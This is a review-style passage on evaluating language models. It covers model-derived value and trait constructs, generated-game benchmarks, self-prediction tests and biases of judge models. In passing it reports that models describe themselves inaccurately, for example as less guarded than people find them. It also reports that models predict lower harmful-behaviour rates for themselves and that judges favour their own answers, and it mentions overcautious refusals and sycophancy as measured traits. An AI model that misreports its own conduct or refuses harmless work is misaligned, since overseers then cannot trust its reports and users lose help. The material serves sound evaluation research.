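GPV can rate any value, but someone still has to choose which values to measure. Most researchers use the ten in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which describes people. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, derive the list from models' own text. The idea comes from personality research, where psychologists have long assumed that important differences between people end up as words in the language. They collected such words from dictionaries and looked for groups that go together. The newer method automates this:

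1. **Collect text.** The researchers gathered about 46,000 value-laden statements from models' answers in three earlier projects, plus a list of values that models had named when asked directly.
2. **Name the values.** A model called Kaleido labelled the statements with the values behind them. Together with the list, this gave 1,183 different values.
3. **Remove near-duplicates.** When two names meant almost the same thing, the pipeline kept the more frequent one, which left 123.
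4. **Measure them.** A language model wrote one advice-seeking question for each value. The researchers put all 123 questions to 33 models under 21 different system prompts, making 693 "subjects", and used GPV to rate the answers.
5. **Group them.** Principal component analysis found sets of values whose scores rise and fall together across subjects.

The result was five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Risk-taking, for example, combines boldness, adventure and change, and counts stability negatively. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 after the researchers dropped some values that did not fit clearly.

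To test the structure, they derived it from half the data and checked how well it described the other half. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, the five factors scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad values and 0.23 for his ten narrower ones. On RMSEA, where lower is better, the five factors did slightly worse, scoring 0.12 against 0.10 and 0.11. Psychologists usually want a comparative fit of at least 0.90, so none of the three describes the data well. Schwartz's theory was also at a disadvantage because an embedding model had to sort the new value words into his categories.

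A more serious problem is that differences between subjects may come from their system prompts. One prompt was neutral. The other 20 told the model what to desire, such as an exciting life full of new experiences, and 19 of them came from Schwartz's theory. If a prompt makes a model praise adventure, boldness and change together, those values will form a group even if they don't go together in models without the prompt. The five factors may therefore partly describe how models act out Schwartz's values. A simple check would be whether the same factors appear among the 33 models with the neutral prompt alone, although 33 subjects are very few for 123 values.

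The approach removes the published questionnaire and its scoring key, but it cannot remove the human vocabulary of values, because the models learned that vocabulary from the same books and websites that discuss Schwartz.

### A questionnaire written for language models

When a model's self-description doesn't match its behaviour, the reason may be that the questionnaire measures human traits that matter little in a chatbot, such as whether it likes parties. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation with a questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers.

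Contreras drew 12 candidate dimensions from research on AI safety and evaluation and wrote 20 statements and five multiple-choice scenarios for each, 300 items in total. One statement reads, "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question". About half of the statements were reverse-keyed. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations. The 12 dimensions only guided the writing of the items, and the models' answers determined the final grouping. Factor analysis of the 240 statements gave five factors based on 100 of them. Only the structure of the construct is therefore model-derived, since no factor could appear for a behaviour that the questions left out.

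The factors passed the internal checks. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each of them. Contreras also compared the factors from the first 15 runs with those from the last 15, using Tucker's congruence coefficient. If x and y are the strengths with which the items belong to a factor in each half, the coefficient is

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

φ was at least 0.957 for all five factors, above the 0.95 that researchers conventionally treat as equivalence. But φ can be high even when two samples rank the items differently. For example, if three items have strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one sample and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in another, φ is still 0.97. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked for this by shuffling the items and found that, on one scale, φ for 10 of the 37 models was no higher than shuffling could produce.

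This is less of a danger for Contreras's factors because many items belong strongly to one factor and hardly at all to the others. The bigger limitation is that both halves contain the same 25 models, so a high φ mainly shows that models answer the same way twice. A harder test is to refit the analysis leaving out one developer's models at a time. Most factors passed, but φ for verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

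To compare the self-descriptions with behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 everyday requests and collected 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Factor | A high score means | Correlation between self-report and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts and engages | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.31 |
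| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | Gives original, opinionated answers | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The average correlation between the models' self-ratings and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings explains little of this weak correlation. A measure with reliability r cannot be expected to correlate more strongly than √r with anything else, so the ceiling for guardedness is 0.79. People saw clear differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' own descriptions did not predict them. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself almost two standard deviations less guarded than average, while people found it slightly more guarded than average.

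Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the ceiling of 0.56, but the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote. This factor has few reverse-keyed items left, so the bias that Meyer and colleagues describe could affect it more than the others.

The new questions rule out one explanation for the mismatch, that human traits do not suit language models. Because the questions were new, memorisation is no longer a plausible explanation either. Models may instead learn to describe a good assistant without learning to behave like one. Contreras suggests that post-training causes this, which seems likely. Even if a model has never seen the questionnaire, public advice that assistants should be concise and avoid needless refusals prepares it for these questions much as a semantic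 duplicate would.

Another explanation is that models answer in a distinct way when given a survey. The scenario items ranked the models quite differently from the statements about the same dimensions, with an average correlation of −0.07. Either way, choosing a new construct is not enough to make self-description a valid measure of behaviour. The new items also won't stay new for long, since Contreras has published the 100-item instrument and the responses.

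### When models supply both the construct and the evidence

Deriving a construct from models reduces the influence of human theories, but it can also mean that nobody outside the process is there to notice a mistake. These methods differ in how much of the process they leave to models.

| Method | Who writes the questions | What determines the structure | Who rates the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
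| GPV | Mostly a language model | An existing theory of values | A rater model |
| Psycho-lexical approach | A language model | Patterns in models' rated answers | A rater model |
| Contreras's questionnaire | A person | Patterns in models' self-reports | The models themselves, with people rating behaviour as a check |

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) derives a structure from models' answers to existing human questionnaires. One component was stronger in items where models attribute experiences to themselves and weaker in socially desirable ones. Human annotations of the items helped to interpret this component and provided a useful external check. But the items still come from human questionnaires, so contamination from known items can affect the construct itself as well as the scores.

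In GPV, the rater, ValueLlama, can itself create correlations between values. Ye, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that ValueLlama has learned which values usually go together and that this may explain the good fit with theory. If it marks every statement in favour of novelty as also supporting independence, the two values will correlate across target models whatever those models wrote. The psycho-lexical approach uses the same rater, so its five factors could partly reflect associations ValueLlama has learned. Evaluators could test this by rating each value on a separate set of answers. A correlation that appears only when both ratings come from the same sentences probably comes from the rater.

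Checking one model with another is not enough, because the two may share assumptions. In Contreras's study, self-reported responsiveness agreed better with judge models' ratings than with human ratings.

Predicting a separate outcome is better evidence, provided the outcome really is separate. Both Ye teams used value scores to predict which of two models is safer according to SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. GPV was right 86% of the time, compared with 57% for self-reports, and the five-factor system reached 87%. But the researchers measured these values from responses to prompts in the same benchmark. A model that refuses to help with a crime shows both respect for rules and safety, so the same behaviour counts towards both scores. The questionnaires didn't have this advantage. A fairer test would measure values from responses to everyday requests for advice, then use them to predict the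 safety scores.

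## Games and self-predictions as test material

In two kinds of test, the correct answers depend on what happens during the test, so there is no published answer key to leak. In one, a language model invents a game and the target model tries to win it. In the other, the target model predicts its own behaviour and the evaluator checks whether it was right. The target model can't have memorised the answers, but it may have practised on the same kind of task, and researchers have already used both kinds of test as training material.

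### How gg-bench makes a game

Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, built a benchmark called gg-bench with a pipeline that works in four steps:

1. OpenAI's o1 model writes a rulebook for a two-player game. It did this 1,000 times independently.
2. o1 turns the rulebook into a program that lists the legal moves, applies the chosen one and decides who has won.
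3. A small neural network, the agent, learns the game by playing against itself for a million steps, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The pipeline saves four versions of it along the way.
4. The target model reads the rulebook and plays 30 matches against one of these versions. Its score is its average win rate over all the games.

In one of the games, Isolation, two players take turns claiming squares in a row of 13. Neither may claim a square next to one already claimed, and the player who leaves the other without a move wins.

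### Filtering out broken and trivial games

Only 126 of the 1,000 games passed the filters. The pipeline dropped games with too many possible moves, games whose programs crashed when random players tried them, and games that GPT-4o-mini could not finish within 100 moves. Finally, each pair of saved agents played six matches. To make sure the target model's opponent could be beaten, the pipeline kept a game only if one agent won more than 80% of the matches, and it used the loser as the opponent.

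Six matches are too few to show that one agent is better than another. If there are no draws, one of two equally good agents will win by at least 5–1 about 22% of the time. Four saved agents make six pairs, so a game of pure luck would pass about three times in four if the pairs were independent. Few such games seem to have passed, though. A model should win half its matches in a game of luck, and the lowest average win rate in the study was 7.4%, so at most about 15% of the games could be pure luck.

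Some games passed although they need very little planning. In Digit Dilemma, players take digits from either end of a random 20-digit line and append them to their own numbers, and the higher number wins. Both numbers end up ten digits long, so the player with the larger first digit wins, and later moves matter only if the first digits are equal.

The filters also don't check whether the program follows the rulebook. The agent learned from the program, but the target model has only the rules, so a mismatch would make the model lose for following the rules. Verma and colleagues checked ten games by hand and found them all correct, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger check. A model from a different family rewrites the program from the rules alone, both programs run with the same random seeds, and any difference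 in outcome disqualifies the game. The two models could still misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

### What the opponent's strength does to the score

In 2025, GPT-4o won 8.9% of its matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 9.5%. The reasoning models did much better, with 31.1% for o3-mini, 32.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 36.3% for o1. o1 had written the games, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1 was within the margin of error, so the results don't show that writing them helped. These models are now several generations old.

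A win rate depends on the opponent as much as on the model. If the evaluator picks a better-trained version of the opposing agent, the model's score falls even though the model hasn't changed. This is a convenient way to adjust the difficulty, as Verma and colleagues point out, but it makes editions of the test hard to compare. New games need newly trained agents, and a drop from 40% to 30% may only mean that the new agents learned their games better. The win rate also doesn't show how far a model is from perfect play.

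For current models, the best evidence comes from a different set of games. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, use a generator written by people to produce card games with betting, and let language models play each other. Each pair plays every deal twice with the seats swapped, so that neither benefits from better cards. A model's strength α comes from fitting

chip margin = α_i − α_j + noise

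to more than 20,000 pairs of deals between twelve models. GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72 chips per game, followed by GPT-5.4 at +0.64, while Claude Fable 5.1 reached +0.45 and Llama 3.3 70B −2.56. The first few are too close to rank with confidence.

These strengths are also relative, because they must sum to zero. But the researchers also calculated perfect play for 27 games. The frontier models were competitive with it, and the weaker ones lost. Perfect play is a fixed standard whichever models take part, but it is available only for games simple enough to solve.

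### Is an invented game really new?

The evidence that gg-bench's games are new is weak. Verma and colleagues used a plagiarism detector to compare the games' programs with each other. The typical game had a similarity of 0.41 to its closest match, compared with 0.72 for known cases of plagiarism. This shows that o1 didn't write the same program over and over, but not that the games differ from those on the web, because a known game with new code and a new name would also pass.

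Isolation, for example, is essentially a game that mathematicians have studied since the 1930s as a form of Dawson's chess. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves, a strategy that many introductions to game theory teach. A model that learned the strategy there has seen a semantic duplicate, even if o1's rulebook was new.

The number and variety of games depend heavily on the writer model. When the team ran the pipeline with GPT-4o, only ten games survived filtering, and eight of those were nearly identical to Tic-Tac-Toe. Filtering also favours simple games. Games about numbers rose from 20% of the collection to 37%, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because their rules are harder to implement.

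Researchers disagree about how much a game must differ from existing ones to count as novel. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) uses 121 variants of Tic-Tac-Toe and counts most of them as novel because nobody had publicly proposed them. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, would reject most of these as variations on a familiar structure. They want games whose rules are hidden or change, so the player has to work them out by playing. By that standard, gg-bench has no novel games, since the target model receives the full rulebook. This standard seems too strict for a test of planning, but it is the right one for a claim that a model can adapt to the unknown.

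Verma and colleagues leave the question of originality to future work. A first step could be to adapt a check from GameSmith, which replays a new game alongside similar ones in its collection and rejects it if every outcome matches. Running this check against a library of classic games would catch at least the closest copies.

Even when the games in a test are new, a model may have trained on similar ones, which is distribution-level exposure. Li and colleagues created 26 new games as training data, which together with three older games gave 336 variants. They trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger model's play and then to play against itself, and its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 64.9. Most of the gain came from imitating the larger model, since training on the same amount of that model's reasoning on other subjects raised the average to 60.8. Still,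 a model trained this way would have practised reading invented rulebooks and choosing legal moves before it was tested on the next edition of gg-bench. Shadarevian and colleagues accept that general strategic knowledge carries over to their games, and say this is what they want to measure.

### AI GameStore starts from human games

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) choose relevance over novelty. They worry that fully automatic generation produces games with little structure or little connection to what people do, so their pipeline starts with popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. It leaves out games that need special knowledge, such as poker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rebuilds each game in JavaScript from a description, and a person plays it and asks for corrections until it works. This takes about half an hour per game.

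People rated the mechanics of the 100 rebuilt games 86 out of 100 for similarity to their sources, compared with 17 for unrelated games. Reviews and strategy guides for the originals could therefore help a model much as a semantic duplicate would. The team keeps 90% of the games private, which protects the new code but not the ideas behind it.

So far, this kind of knowledge has not been enough for models to play well. The best of seven models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, reached 8.5% of the median human score. That figure is easy to misread because it is a geometric mean in which the lowest possible score for a game is 1%. A model that matched the human median on half the games and scored the minimum on the rest would get √(100 × 1) = 10%. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games, so a typical score of about 27% on the others would produce the 8.5%.

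A human median is easier to interpret than a win rate against a trained agent. It isn't very precise here, because 106 people played ten games each, which gives only about 11 players per game. The models had to read screenshots and choose key presses for one second of play at a time, so a low score can reflect poor vision as well as poor planning. Slow reactions seem to matter less, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games as on other games.

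Neither benchmark is a test of general intelligence, although both teams use the term. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that two-player games with one winner leave out social intelligence. Winning such games shows that a model can plan under fixed rules with a clear goal, but few jobs have either.

### Predicting one's own answers

A self-prediction test asks a model what it would do, then checks the prediction against its actual behavior. Unlike a self-report questionnaire, it has a correct answer for every question. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) uses nine such tasks. In the simplest, the evaluator runs the target model on a prompt and on an edited version of it, and notes whether the usual answer changes. In a separate conversation, the model sees both prompts and predicts whether its answer would change.

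One prompt is a school problem in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The edit adds a false note that Alex's "recorded weight is 497 lb", which is one pound too low. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in only three. All three models had predicted that their answer would stay the same, but only Claude's prediction was correct.

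The key has to come from the test itself because the correct prediction differs between models. It is "yes" for GPT-5.5 and "no" for Claude Opus 4.7, and could change with the next version of either. A leaked key for one model would therefore be of limited help to another. Even training a model on its own key can fail, because the training may change the behaviour that the key describes. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) observed this in *Strangers to Themselves* when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour.

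However, Zeng and colleagues took the underlying questions from GSM8K, HumanEval and two other public benchmarks. In one task, the model has to predict its own output. A model that has memorised the answer to a question, say 623, will both give that answer and predict that it will. Contamination from the public benchmarks can therefore still raise the score.

The answer key also depends partly on chance. For their comparison of 18 models, Zeng and colleagues ran each prompt once, and several of the reasoning models always sample their answers at random. With a single run, the correct prediction for Claude in the weight problem would have come out as "yes" about three times in ten, and no self-knowledge could predict when that would happen. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 30 responses per prompt. It counts an edit as effective if it moves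 the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it moves the rate by 15 or less, and it leaves out the cases in between.

### When "no change" scores 90%

Suppose that edits change 10 of a model's 100 answers. Always predicting "no change" then scores 90% without any knowledge of the model. Zeng and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score b of the best constant guess from the raw score s:

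skill = s − b

If a share f of the answers change, b is the larger of f and 1 − f. This is how three predictors would do in the example:

| Predictor | Changes caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 | Raw score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Informative but imperfect | 6 | 8 | 88% | −0.02 |
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.10 |

The correction exposes the constant guess, but it also gives a negative score to the imperfect predictor, which identifies most of the changes. Averaging the predictor's accuracy on the answers that changed (60%) and on those that didn't (91%) would give 76%, compared with 50% for the constant guess.

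The perfect predictor scores only 0.10, while a model whose answers change half the time could score up to 0.50. On most of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, even perfect predictions could not reach a skill of 1, though they describe the best overall skill, 0.147 for DeepSeek-V3.1, as far from that ceiling. Dividing the skill by its maximum, 1 − b, would make the scores easier to compare.

Designers can also choose questions that keep a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues take up to two effective and two ineffective edits for each behaviour, so a constant answer scores close to 50%. Self-prediction tests can have the same problem. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) asks models to predict the first, second or third word of their own answer, and a model that usually begins with "The" could do well on the first word by always predicting "The".

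### Self-prediction is not self-knowledge

A model can predict its own behaviour well from knowledge of how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with 12 models and nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy and lying under pressure. They correlated predicted rates with measured rates, so a constant guess scores zero.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
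|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, with the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the same items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. A partial exception was the two tests of whether agents break the policies they work under, where models differ most in their behaviour. On those tests, questions about the model itself did better than general ones by about 0.2. But other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well on average, so even this advantage is poor evidence of self-knowledge. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that a trained Qwen model could predict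 Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model could.

A self-prediction test has no answer key, but this protects it only partly because training can still help a model predict its own behavior. Papers and forum posts about chatbots that give in to pushback presumably help a model predict that it will do the same. Zeng and colleagues trained three models on self-prediction questions made from about 100 other datasets, and all three improved on the benchmark, though they may not have gained any insight into why they behave as they do.

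A high score also doesn't mean the model behaves well, since a model could correctly predict that it will flatter its users. The predictions can't replace a behavioural test either, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt. Self-predictions would be most useful for situations that are too expensive or dangerous to stage, but their bias also matters most there. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

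## Scoring open-ended answers

Fresh free-form prompts make memorised answers less useful, but they make the result depend much more on the scorer. When a program generates an arithmetic problem, it also calculates the answer. There is no stored answer for a new conversation with Marta, the user in the Bloom example who thinks her dog sends her thoughts. Many different replies would be good, and the pipeline has to grade whatever the target model writes.

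A program is the best scorer when it can calculate or test correctness, as with a final number, a finished game or code that has to run. A rubric suits answers with several parts that a reader can check separately, such as medical advice that should name a drug interaction, explain the risk and suggest an alternative. Generators can fill in rubric templates when they have the true values, but a judge model usually still has to apply the criteria. A judge model given only a general description suits qualities such as sycophancy, which people find easier to recognise than to reduce to a list of signs.

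Gupta and colleagues recommend Bloom for this last group. They warn that it is less suitable for checking whether a complex mathematical solution is right, whether code works or whether an agent finished its task, because the judge may not be capable enough. Bloom's agent tests also use simulated tools, so there may be no real result to check.

### Length, position and family

Judge models can reward or punish features unrelated to an answer's quality, such as its length. In a test by Apartsin and Aperstein, the correlation between score and answer length was −0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and +0.23 for the small model SmolLM2. For the average score of a four-judge panel, it was only 0.01, because the judges' biases happened to cancel out.

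Judges can also favour an answer because of its position. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner 55.4% of the time. Indecision alone cannot explain this rate, because a judge that picked at random would change its choice only half the time. The judges also chose the first answer 78% of the time. Averaging the two orders cancels this error, but it turns every reversed pair into a tie, so any real difference between those answers is lost. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

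A judge's preference for its own model family is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers should often win whoever judges them. Awuni and colleagues show how much this affects the measurement. The table's last column makes the obvious comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and for the others. The column before it compares different judges' support for the same family's answers. Figures are percentages of comparisons won, with ties counting half, and differences are in percentage points.

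| Family answering | Wins, same-family judge | Wins, other judges | Difference between judges | Own family minus others, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi are equally biased. The obvious comparison makes Qwen look badly biased and Yi unbiased because Qwen writes better answers. Familiarity seems to explain part of the bias. Judges gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability they gave to tokens of other text, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

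Current models have the same bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

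All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. This slightly overstates how far a judge moves its own answer up, because the other judges also push that answer down when they promote their own. If every judge promotes its own answer by d places, the formula gives 8d/7, so d is about 1.07. Neither giving the judges a rubric nor telling them who had written each answer removed the bias. Some of it may be disagreement about medicine, since a model that favours one treatment will both recommend it and rank it highly, but that still raises the model's score.

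Some tests have found no such bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports no strong pattern, but it checked whether judges were more lenient towards their own family than towards others, the same comparison that made Yi look unbiased. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) is better evidence because it subtracted both human ratings and the other judges' ratings of the same answers. It found no significant effect for any of three families. The size of the bias therefore seems to depend on the task and the judges, and evaluators should measure it for each new test.

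### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's own writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. It arises when the judge is related to the model that produced the target's training data. The study did not examine relationships between the judge and the writer of the test prompts, though the term is easy to misread that way.

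The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. These "students" then competed in pairs on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the teachers as judges. For students i and j, the leakage score is

½ [(W_ii − W̄_i) / W̄_i + (W_jj − W̄_j) / W̄_j]

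W_ii is student i's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and W̄_i is its average win rate over the two teachers. If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is.

That was the average for the Mistral models trained on outputs from GPT-4o and Gemini. The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that generated the training data.

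| Judge and writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage was close to zero between the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so sharing a model with the judge does not always cause leakage. Where leakage occurred, it was stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics, and it grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no clear safe threshold. Training students on the teacher's preferences between answers, instead of on its answers, reduced the leakage score to 5.2%.

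Most of what a student picks up from its teacher seems to be writing style. The judges were roughly at chance in recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three teachers had trained a student 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

A judge model can favor a student model trained on its outputs even if no test item, exact or reworded, entered the training data, so this bias falls outside the definition of contamination used here. It inflates scores in a similar way, however, and new prompts don't prevent it because the student answers every question in its teacher's style. Evaluators can choose a judge from another developer, but many developers train on text from other companies' models without disclosing which. A more practical check is to score the same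 answers with several unrelated judges and see whether a model's rank changes with the judge.

### CoEval's panel of judges

Apartsin and Aperstein's CoEval uses judges from different companies and, by default, averages their scores equally. GPT-4o-mini was both a judge and a candidate in the medical and legal tests, although the paper describes the design as one in which no model scores its own family. Dropping same-company judges changed the scores by at most 0.016 and didn't change any rankings.

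CoEval can also weight the judges without human labels. Each judge's weight is proportional to its average agreement with the panel. If three judges have agreements of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, dividing each by their sum of 1.6 gives weights of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. If they then score an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the plain average is 0.63, but the weighted average is 0.81 because the third judge's score has little weight.

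A second set of weights applies to the questions. A question's weight d_i is proportional to the variance of the models' scores on it, so a question on which every model does equally well counts for nothing. With both sets of weights scaled to sum to 1, model m's total is

Σ_i d_i Σ_j w_j s_mij

where w_j is the weight of judge j and s_mij is its score for the model's answer to question i.

In the paper's main result, this method recovered the known ranking of 13 models with a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the plain average. Weighting only the questions gave 0.94, so most of the gain came from ignoring questions that did not separate the models. The conditions were favourable because the models ranged from GPT-4o down to Llama 3.2 1B, and the questions came from public science benchmarks with stored answers, not from CoEval's own generator. A judge that knows the science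 can mark such answers right or wrong, which is much easier than grading advice or a summary.

On open-ended summaries, the panel's scores correlated at only 0.23 with an automatic comparison to reference summaries. A single GPT-4o judge reached 0.26, a difference within the margin of error. The automatic comparison measures similarity to one reference, so it may understate how good the judges were. Even so, the 0.95 does not hold for the free-form questions CoEval was built for.

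Weighting questions by variance can also amplify the effect of contamination. If a question has leaked to one of the models, that model may score much higher on it than the others, and the resulting variance gives the question more weight. A faulty rubric that suits one model's habits would have the same effect.

The judge weights protect against judges that are faulty in unrelated ways. In one test, three faulty judges were added: one gave random scores, one gave constant scores, and one preferred bad answers. The plain average's correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.238 to 0.126, while the weighted average's correlation stayed at 0.228. But when five judges with the same systematic error joined four competent ones, the faulty group became the consensus and reversed the ranking.

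### When judges share a bias

Apartsin and Aperstein rely on different companies' models making different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people per item. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth

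k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this is 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Using models from different companies did not help much either. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with one judge per family was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely improved on a simple majority vote. These were all classification tasks, so judges of longer answers may be more independent. However, on a separate test of choosing the better of two replies, the panel was equivalent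 to 1.99 independent judges.

Contreras's study of 25 models may show a bias that judges share with the models they rate. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness (how well they adapt to and engage with users) correlated at .53 with ratings from three judge models but only .18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. No judge rated models from its own developer, so a direct preference for its own model family does not explain the difference. The length and formatting of the answers do not explain it either. The judges and the models they rated may have learned the same picture of a good assistant.

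The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the two correlations has a p-value of .04, from a single test on only 25 models, without correction for multiple comparisons. Five such tests, one for each trait in the study, would produce at least one p-value this low by chance about a fifth of the time. Noise in the human ratings also explains part of the gap, since correcting for it raises the lower correlation from .18 to .26.

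Still, CoEval's weights would not reveal a shared bias of this kind. If two judges with weights of 0.50 and 0.44 overrate a confident, well-organised reply, a third judge that notices the reply ignores the user's question has almost no effect on the score, because its weight is only 0.06. Agreement between judges can expose a broken one, but finding an error they all make requires outside evidence, such as human ratings.

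### Checking Bloom's judge against people

For Bloom, Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus agreed best with the human labels at the two ends of the scale, where agreement matters most for a test that counts conversations scoring at least 7 out of 10.

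This is encouraging, but the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes that the two winning models made, and it acknowledges that this probably helped them. The sample of 40 transcripts is also small, so the correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The transcripts cover twelve behaviours, with three or four each on average, which is too few to show that the judge works for delusional sycophancy in particular. The team also chose transcripts from across the full range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than in a test where most conversations have similar scores.

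A rank correlation is also unaffected by constant errors. If a judge scored every conversation one point too high, its correlation would still be 0.86, but every 6 would become a 7 and count as sycophantic. Evaluators who report the share of conversations above a threshold should check how often the judge and people place a conversation on different sides of it.

Repeated scoring measures a judge's consistency. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably. A consistent judge makes results easier to reproduce, but its scores can still be wrong.

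Replacing a judge also breaks comparisons with earlier results. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when they altered the make-up of a family-balanced panel. A pipeline should save every answer so that a new judge can rescore the older models' answers.

### Rubrics written by models

One possible remedy for many of these problems is a rubric, a list of detailed criteria that a model can write for each new prompt. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how good such rubrics are, using 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Experts also wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. This table shows how often three judges agreed with the human choice.

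| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Seven judges performed 22 to 28 points better with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they generated themselves. One prompt is a question about what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, with no interest rate given. The human rubric gives credit for asking for the rate, but the generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

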